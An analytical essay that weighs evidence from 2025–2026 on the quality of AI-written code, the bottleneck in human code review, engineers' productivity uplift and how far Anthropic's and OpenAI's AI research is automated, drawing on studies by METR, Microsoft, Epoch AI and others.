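Anthropic judges code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. It has better evidence on whether the code works. Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks staff gave it, where the engineer didn't know in advance what the answer would look like, rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Staff also corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less often.

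However, another Claude decided which sessions had succeeded. It counted a session as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. An engineer who doesn't notice a bug won't ask for a correction, so some of the successes may contain bugs that appeared later. The tasks people choose to delegate also change as the models improve. An increase of 50 percentage points is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the exact figure of 76% is less certain.

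Success rates also depend heavily on how success is defined. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code users in general, 91% to 92% of sessions in which the user had at least intermediate expertise were at least partly successful. Only 28% to 33% met a stricter standard, which required full success and hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Many of the other sessions may have fully succeeded without leaving such evidence.

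Anthropic relies on its staff's opinions to judge whether other engineers can build on the code. Many of them thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code at the company in late 2025 and roughly as good by May 2026, though not all agreed. Their opinions are some evidence, because they are skilled engineers who read the code every day. But they also work for the company that sells Claude, and some no longer write code by hand, which makes a fair comparison harder.

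In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained of subtle conceptual errors, overcomplicated code and unused leftovers in AI-written code. Tests are bad at catching all three. A program twice as long as it needs to be can still pass its tests, and so can one based on a misunderstanding of what the user wanted, if the tests are based on the same misunderstanding.

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) measured this gap between passing tests and being good enough to keep. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model a real bug report and codebase, then runs tests on its fix. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests as they normally would, without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged.

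The maintainers accepted 68% of those human changes, so METR adjusted the models' scores for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. For example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug, which supports Karpathy's complaint about conceptual errors.

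METR's agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas an engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI can send a change back until it is right. METR therefore did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out before the improvements of late 2025. METR's finding agrees with what Anthropic's staff say about that period, but it can't be used to check what they say about 2026.

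*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports more favourable results from real projects. It compares 33,596 pull requests written by five coding agents with 4,027 written by people, all from public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan followed merged changes for 90 days to see whether anyone undid them, and searched the code for patterns that often indicate security problems, such as a password written directly into a program.

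| | Codex | Claude Code | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed per pull request | 63 | 495 | 52 |
| Merged pull requests reverted within 90 days | 6.1% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Pull requests with at least one security warning sign | 2.5% | 9.5% | 4.6% |

Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as changes written by people. Claude Code's revert rate did not differ significantly from the human rate, partly because the study included only 267 of its merged pull requests. Claude Code's changes were twice as likely as people's to contain a security warning sign, but they were also more than nine times as long, and the difference per line was negligible.

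These results don't prove that Codex writes better code than people do, because developers may have given it small, clearly specified jobs that were unlikely to go wrong. Kraishan detected reverts from the messages attached to later changes to the same file, so the count misses code that someone rewrote without saying so in the message. Still, if AI-written code had been as bad as some critics feared, more of it should have been reverted within three months.

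Other researchers have found more problems. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a comparison in which AI-generated code had 63% more "code smells", signs of poor design that may make it harder to change later. It also cites research in which AI tools sped up development until growing complexity slowed it again. Ninety days may be too short to notice that slowdown. Kraishan's warning signs mostly concern security, so code could do well in that study and still be hard to maintain.

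The independent evidence suggests that the 2025 models often wrote code good enough to keep, but that passing the tests was not a reliable sign of this. The claim that quality has since reached parity rests mainly on the word of Anthropic's employees. I expect quality has improved a lot, because the models have become much better at finishing tasks, but neither METR nor Kraishan tested the models that those employees were judging.

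Around the end of March 2026, an update to Claude Code exposed about 500,000 lines of its source code. The update included a file meant for internal debugging, which pointed to an archive of the code. Anthropic blamed "a release packaging issue caused by human error", according to Axios' *500,000 lines of Anthropic code leaked* (2026). If that is right, the leak had nothing to do with the quality of the code Claude writes.

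Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains* (2026) reported that, during the same period, users complained that Claude had become worse, and some accused Anthropic of secretly downgrading it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. One, in March, reduced the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. Another, in April, added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the coding worse. The company later reversed both decisions.

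The other change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing reasoning on every turn, so Claude lost its record of why it had done things and repeated itself. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or a person wrote the faulty code. It was probably Claude, given how much of the company's code Claude wrote at the time, but people make mistakes like this too. The bug got past several human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and employees' own use of the product, and then took more than a week to track down.

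### Why human review became the bottleneck

Anthropic says it has run into Amdahl's law with code review. Under this law, the stages of a process that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. For example, if a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, an agent that reduced the writing time to nothing would make the whole process only five times faster, because the review would still take an hour.

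By March 2026, code output per engineer at Anthropic had tripled in a year. The time people had to review it had not, and reviewers were skimming many pull requests rather than reading them carefully. An engineer who spent all 22 working days in April reviewing the 800 API fixes would have had about 13 minutes for each. That may be enough for a simple, repetitive fix, but it is not much for a change to unfamiliar code.

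The figures from Lopopolo's team make careful reading seem even less plausible. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. At the reported 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 new lines a day while also directing the agents. The team made human review optional and accepted that some mistakes would get through, because agents could correct them with little effort. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible in a project that produced code more slowly. It would also be riskier in software where mistakes do more damage or are harder to notice.

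The team still needed people to check that the product worked, and this became its bottleneck. So the engineers gave Codex the ability to open the application, take screenshots and read the logs. Given a bug report, Codex can now record a video of the bug, fix the bug and record another video showing that it is gone.

Outside the two companies, Kraishan also found that Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a person to start reviewing them, compared with one to four hours for the other agents' pull requests. The most likely reason is that Claude Code's were longer.

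Anthropic's main response was the automated reviewer. After it was introduced, the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines. In one case, it flagged a single-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer said they would not have caught the problem themselves. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, although a busy engineer might ignore a bad comment without marking it.

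Anthropic ran its AI reviewer on past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. That is impressive, because those bugs had already got past engineers whom Anthropic considers among the best in the world. But they were also the bugs that mattered most, and two-thirds of them would still have reached users. The test does not support Cherny's claim in June that the reviewing agents catch "pretty much every bug".

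Better models should raise that fraction. When Anthropic went back to the change that had made Claude forgetful, Opus 4.6 still missed the bug, but Opus 4.7 found it once it could also read the related codebases. But when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, the review adds little if both agents misunderstand something in the same way. A person is more likely to make different mistakes, but that helps little if they only skim the change before approving it.

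Cherny expects the bottleneck to keep moving. It has already moved from code review to maintainability and security, and Anthropic now schedules agents to tidy the codebase and scan it for vulnerabilities. Claude has also begun to suggest work for itself, and on many mornings Cherny finds pull requests that nobody asked for, already tested and with screenshots attached. Somebody still has to decide whether Anthropic wants them. That requires understanding the software, which engineers used to learn by writing it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

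## How much more does each engineer get done?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March survey of the company's research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much. Neither figure shows that anyone there accomplishes four or eight times as much. People who discuss AI and productivity often confuse four quantities: the lines of code someone merges, the tasks they finish, the time they save on a given task, and the value of what they produce. AI can multiply the lines of code while adding much less value.

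Researchers have not agreed on how to measure engineers' productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 markers of productivity or related outcomes, with a single study typically using five. It concluded that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

### Output and uplift

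Uplift is how many times more a person produces with AI than they would without it. It differs from output because people take on different tasks once AI makes some of them easy.

Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day fixing four important bugs, at two hours each. With an agent, each fix takes an hour and a half, so the engineer fixes the same four bugs in six hours and uses the other two to build eight small tools, at 15 minutes each. Each tool would have taken two hours by hand, so the engineer would not have built any of them. Suppose also that each fix is worth 10 points to the company and takes 100 lines of code, while each tool is worth 2 points and takes 300 lines.

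| Illustrative figures | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines merged | 400 | 2,800 | 7 |
| Tasks finished | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Time to fix the original four bugs | 8 hours | 6 hours | 1.33 |
| Value produced | 40 points | 56 points | 1.4 |

The engineer's uplift is 1.4. But if asked how long the day's work would have taken without AI, the engineer could truthfully say 24 hours, three times as long as it took with AI.

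METR (2026) showed that this ordering holds generally, provided that people spend their time sensibly. The gain in value is at least as large as the time saved on the old tasks, because people can also switch to work that AI has made faster. It is no larger than the time saved on the new tasks, because that measure counts hours that nobody would have spent doing the work by hand. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it faster "Cadillac tasks". In one of METR's examples, AI makes pull requests five times faster to write but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer's gain is 67% measured by time saved on the old tasks, 124% by value and 200% by time saved on the new tasks.

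A similar gap appears across the software industry. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) summarises research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that AI tools increased the number of commits (saved changes to code) more than the number of projects or releases. The number of new applications on software marketplaces also grew, but total use did not rise to match.

### Eight times as much code

The amount of code merged per engineer at Anthropic hardly changed between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic dates the first rise to 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and a steeper one to 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

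Anthropic describes the eightfold figure as the output of a typical engineer, but Kwa treats it as an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. A few people running hundreds of agents could raise that average a good deal even if most of their colleagues worked as before.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The company still takes the figure as a sign of acceleration, which is reasonable, since output had been flat for four years before the agents were introduced.

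### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) published the results that December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, along with 53 interviews and an analysis of internal Claude Code use. On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. They recalled that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and it had made them 20% more productive. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

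Most of the gain came from higher output. For almost every kind of task, respondents reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some spent longer because they had to clean up Claude's code or work out what it did.

Respondents also estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped with. If Claude helped with 59% of their work, about 16% of all their work was new. The new work included dashboards, documentation, and experiments that would not have been worth running by hand. Some of it was probably valuable, but not enough to do before.

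Anthropic also saw merged pull requests per engineer per day rise by 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code, and took this as rough support for the 50% estimate. The support is weak, because small extra jobs also raise the number of pull requests. Anthropic acknowledged that people who were especially engaged with Claude may have been more likely to respond to the survey, and that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product because their responses weren't anonymous.

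By March 2026, employees were using Claude Mythos Preview. That month, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams on how their output with it compared with what they would have produced without any AI models. The median answer was around four times as much. According to Anthropic's summary, the question covered the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. METR describes this as a Slack poll, and Anthropic discusses the method further in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 4.7.

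Asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway should exclude projects that exist only because of Claude. It might not exclude extra work within a project, such as a chart or a second run of an analysis that the researcher would once have skipped.

Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about their biases or exactly what the question meant, and METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

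A poll of 130 people is a big improvement on Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, each of which had fewer than 20 respondents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. A larger sample solves only the first problem. If most respondents err in the same direction, polling more people will not correct the error.

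### The 2025 trial

The best evidence that developers misjudge AI's effect comes from an experiment with tools that are now old. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, for which METR recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

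The developers defined their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so access to AI could not skew the results by leading them to choose easier work or split one job into several. The measure was how long each task took, including changes made after review. When they could use AI, developers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

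Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

This slowdown is weak evidence about coding agents in 2026. Anthropic cites METR's estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour and a half, shorter than the average task in the trial. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6's was 12 hours. The developers in the trial also all knew their projects well, which gave AI less room to help, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues wrote at the time that future models might speed up developers even in this setting.

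The developers may have kept misjudging AI's effect on their speed after it stopped slowing them down, because better models don't make uplift easier to estimate. Estimating it means comparing the work they did with the work they might have done without AI, which they never see. That comparison may even be getting harder, since an engineer who hasn't typed code for five months may no longer remember accurately how long it used to take.

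Kwa attributes part of the error in the trial to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff do not share. In its 2025 staff study, Anthropic also objected that the conditions METR linked to the slowdown, such as complex codebases and unwritten knowledge, closely match the work its employees do themselves rather than give to AI. This is a good reason to expect AI to speed them up, but it doesn't show that they can judge by how much.

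METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians on three questions about value ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. A respondent who had speed in mind could therefore easily have given Anthropic a figure closer to four than to two.

Even the value estimates may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they may also have overcorrected or had work that AI helps with less. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so we can't infer from the survey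 how much technical workers in general gain.

### Measuring newer agents

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases, using newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Taken at face value, the 18% cut means the returning developers worked about 1.2 times as fast with AI.

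METR doubts these numbers because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed some of the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to work without their agents.

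The tasks that stayed in the study had problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long either task took. METR believes the measured speedup is probably a lower bound for these developers, but considers its data very weak evidence of the true speedup's size.

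*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post from March 2026, tries to account for the missing people and tasks. It fills the gaps with deliberately high estimates, based on the developers and tasks that gained most, and gets a speedup of about 20%. That is still modest, but the true speedup could be higher, because the people who refused to take part could have gained more than anyone who stayed.

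METR is redesigning its experiments in response. Its options include running shorter and better-paid trials, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and having each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it might discourage even more of those who depend on agents from taking part.

METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while everyone else averaged between 1 and 1.5.

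METR regards these numbers as a soft upper limit on uplift. The model usually estimated longer times than people did, and the sessions leave out meetings and everything else done without Claude Code. The sessions also include a lot of work that would not have happened without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests from one employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, applied a similar method to OpenAI's Codex, whose code is public. It had three AI models estimate how long every merged pull request would have taken without AI, then added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors by day. In the last quarter of 2025, 1% of their working days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI. That rose to 5% in the next quarter and 8% in the second quarter of 2026. The timing fits reports from many programmers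 that agents became much more useful at the end of 2025.

On three-quarters of days in that last quarter, though, the estimate was still below 12 hours, so very productive days were unusual, at least in this codebase. Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The estimates are also rough. For the median pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest.

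The largest study of recent agents comes from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026, as Microsoft rolled out Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent. It estimated that engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The gain lasted all four months, so it probably wasn't due only to initial enthusiasm.

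Microsoft did not assign the tools at random. Engineers who had been opening more pull requests were more likely to try Copilot CLI, so the researchers had to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without an agent. That makes the result less reliable than a randomized trial's, but the study avoids the main problem with METR's study because nobody had to give up AI to be included.

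A 24% gain is much smaller than Anthropic's eightfold rise, but the two companies measured different things. Microsoft's engineers already had AI chat, autocomplete and an agent in their code editors, so the study measured what command-line agents added to older AI tools. Anthropic compared 2026 with a time when its engineers wrote nearly all their code themselves. Microsoft also counted pull requests, which doesn't capture any increase in their length, and its engineers did not have Anthropic's early access to unreleased models. Even so, the result suggests that giving engineers a coding agent is not enough to produce anything close to an eightfold gain.

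### From code to uplift

Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for the total output of Anthropic's researchers. In his simplest model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else the researcher does. If coding took up a fraction *β* of the researcher's time before AI, and the amount of code rises by a factor of *M* while everything else stays the same, then:

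*uplift = M^β*

With *β* at one half and *M* at 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would shift their time away from coding, leaving far more for everything else, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to end up with eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of the day coding, and a smaller increase in speed would explain the same amount of code.

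Other assumptions affect the estimate more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, as it may have done in METR's first trial, the estimate drops to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done. In the model, people writing so much code is evidence that the code is worth writing, even if they write some of it because working with agents is fun. On the other hand, Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code, which must be too pessimistic.

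Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published before Anthropic's eightfold figure, gave a lower estimate. It used a demanding definition of uplift, which was how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, including in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to make up for losing AI altogether. By that definition, a fourfold uplift would help as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without getting tired. Redwood Research guessed that the real uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It stressed its low confidence, but believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

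Many people who answer "four" may be answering an easier question, which is how much longer last week's work would take without AI. It might well take them four times as long, but without AI they would have done different work and skipped the parts that weren't worth the effort, such as the eight small tools the engineer built. Redwood Research therefore asked Anthropic to publish the question and to survey people who understood the different definitions. METR would also ask managers, who might judge the value of their teams' work more accurately than the people doing it.

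An uplift of around twofold fits the evidence on Anthropic in mid-2026 better than a fourfold one. It is close to Kwa's estimate after allowing for wordier code, and to the upper end of what technical workers told METR about value. Redwood Research's guess was lower, but it came before the latest rise in output. For the uplift to be fourfold, Anthropic's researchers must have judged their own gains accurately, though the company thinks they were too optimistic. AI must also have sped up much of their work besides coding.

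## Can the models do research, or only write the code for it?

Coding is only one step in AI research, and an agent could write all of a project's code without doing any of the others. A researcher also has to choose a question, design an experiment that could answer it, run it, interpret the results and decide what to do next.

Suppose a team wants to test whether a language model learns faster when it is trained on easy text before hard text. The table lists the steps of that project and roughly who does each one at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026.

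| Step | In this project | Who mostly does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Study the order of the training text rather than something else | People |
| Design an experiment | Train one small model on text in random order and another on easy text first | People and agents together |
| Implement it | Write code that sorts the text and trains both models | Agents, though people often step in on long tasks |
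| Run it | Start the training, watch it and restart it after a crash | Agents, with people supervising |
| Interpret the results | Work out whether the second model did better because of the order or because of a bug | People and agents together |
| Decide what comes next | Drop the idea, or pay for a test on a much larger model | People, except in small projects with an automatic score |

OpenAI looked at how its researchers' agents divided their output among similar steps, using a classification from Epoch AI that *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposed for tracking the automation of AI research. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest part of their output. By August, the agents were producing more in every category, and their work on technical help and on monitoring training runs had grown noticeably. High-level planning was still a tiny part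 of the total.

OpenAI counted tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. A decision takes far fewer tokens than the code that carries it out, so planning would be a small part of the output even if agents did all of it. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and this statement is better evidence of who does the planning than the token count is.

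### Implementing and running experiments

OpenAI has also measured how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed without human intervention 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers changed what they delegated over the same period, so some of the improvement may have come from people learning which tasks suit an agent.

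The success rate depends heavily on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Checking a run is probably easier because the question is narrow and the logs often contain the answer. Inference code has to be correct, very fast, and compatible with a lot of existing software.

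A 75% failure rate is compatible with AI writing most of the code. An agent that can't finish a job alone can still write every line of the version an engineer merges after several rounds of correction.

Agents are also good at repeating published research. CORE-Bench, a benchmark that Anthropic cites, tests whether a model can rerun a paper's analysis with its code and data and get the same results. Models scored about 20% in 2024 and close to the maximum fifteen months later. Repeating a study takes no new ideas, but original research depends on the same practical skills.

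Anthropic tests these skills by giving every new model the same small optimisation problem. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as it can while still passing every correctness test. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

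Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. A person with a month might get much further, so we can't conclude that Claude is 13 times better than people at this work. The speedup also depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup in real training. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all had the same task. On that task, Anthropic's claim that Claude became "superhuman" in under a year seems fair.

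Later tests suggest the same. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models were rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

The speed test involves some research, since Claude has to guess what is slowing the code down, change it and interpret the new timing. But the timing shows clearly whether each change worked, and faster code is obviously worth having.

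### A research project with a score

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude-powered agents the much more open-ended AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, and used the results to decide what to try next.

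Anthropic scored the work against two reference points. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. A method's score was the share of the gap between them that it closed:

*gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model, trained on correct answers, gets 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, which would bring the strong model to 64.6% in this example. The agents recovered 97%, which would bring it to 79.4%.

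The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people working 40-hour weeks, who would have put in about 80 hours. The agents used roughly $18,000 of computing time, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. METR paid the developers in its 2025 trial $150 an hour. At that rate, the two researchers' 80 hours would have cost $12,000, so the agents' total cost was about 50% higher.

More important limits come from how people set up the project. They chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so an agent could check whether a new idea had worked by looking at its score. Most research questions don't come with a baseline and an upper limit to score against, and working out what to measure is often a large part of the research.

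The result also failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the size that companies sell. Anthropic doesn't explain why in its summary. Perhaps the agents, searching for anything that raised a score, found methods that depended on quirks of the small models they were using. Human researchers make the same mistake, but an agent that runs hundreds of experiments has more chances to make it.

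People did the first step of the project and built its measure of success, so Anthropic is too generous in calling it the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project end to end. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, so Claude can do more than carry out a researcher's instructions.

Anthropic's staff describe their everyday work in similar terms. One said that "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them" about ten times faster than before. With little help, Claude produced results for another in a day or two, and that person would have been "mildly impressed" if a junior colleague had done the same.

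### Choosing the next step

Research without a score depends on many small decisions about what to try next. To test Claude on these decisions, Anthropic picked 129 moments from its researchers' open-ended Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. At each one, the researcher had chosen a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Anthropic showed various models only the work from before that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

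Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, which made their decisions easier to improve on, so these percentages do not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. In those cases, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

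If a model beats the researcher at 64% of detours and 20% of strong moves, it will beat the researcher at half of all decisions only if about 68% of the decisions are detours. Skilled researchers probably don't go wrong that often, so the models probably beat them at fewer than half. The calculation is crude because the 20% is a rounded figure for several models and most real decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clearly strong.

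Claude was the judge, but it doesn't seem to have simply preferred Claude's suggestions, because it would then have preferred them in the second test too. A harder problem is that the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led but could only imagine where the model's would have led. This biases the judge against the researcher when the researcher's choice was a detour, and against the model when that choice worked. To remove this bias, Anthropic would have to carry out both suggestions and compare the results, which would be much more expensive.

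The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is more informative than either model's percentage. Both models faced the same 129 moments, so Anthropic's choice of moments can't easily explain why the newer model did better. The gain is about 17 more wins, and with so few moments, each percentage could be off by 8 or 9 points through chance alone. Claude has probably become better at suggesting a way out of a bad direction, but how much better is uncertain.

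### Anthropic's automation index

Each of these tests covers a narrow part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a broader measure, an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Its main result was that Claude "leads" 26% of the work. Anthropic gives "leads" a particular meaning, so Campbell (2026) was right to keep the quotation marks in the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

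*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the fullest press account of the method. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks by sampling its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 542 entries, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned a level of automation.

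The levels come from Epoch AI and resemble those used for self-driving cars. They run from AL0, where AI plays no part, through AI assistance and collaboration to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer whether to deploy it.

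In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the work. By August it led about 26%, and more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above. None was at AL5. So the most common arrangement in August, covering roughly two-thirds of the work, was still for Claude to do a substantial part without leading.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. Suppose Claude needed three corrections on a typical task in February and one in August. If the line between collaborating and leading falls at two corrections, the whole category moves up a level at once. So an index with sharp boundaries can stay flat while models improve steadily, then rise quickly when many tasks cross a boundary together.

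Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so a ten-hour job counts ten times as much as a one-hour job. This is a sensible way to measure how much work Claude has taken over, but a poor way to measure who controls the research, because choosing what to study can take very little time. If a team spends 5 hours out of every 100 choosing its experiments, Claude could lead 95% of the work while people chose every experiment. The sample may also miss some of these choices, since a researcher who decides to change direction on the way home leaves no record of the decision.

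Claude both investigates the work and assigns the level, so any tendency it has to overrate AI's contribution would affect both stages. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and data, partly so that they can monitor measurements like this one.

METR, an outside group, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and interviews with staff. According to the website Globaia, METR concluded that AI was mainly assisting researchers and could not yet make major contributions on its own to the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers described "signs of life". That fits with the index, in which no work was at AL5. Other people can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted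 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

### Agent-workdays

OpenAI's best-known figure measures how long agents work. In September 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, it reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

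An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculates that the average of 3.1 agent-workdays equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. OpenAI counts subagents and adds together the hours of agents that run at the same time, so a researcher could reach about that average by running three agents for eight hours or 25 agents for one hour.

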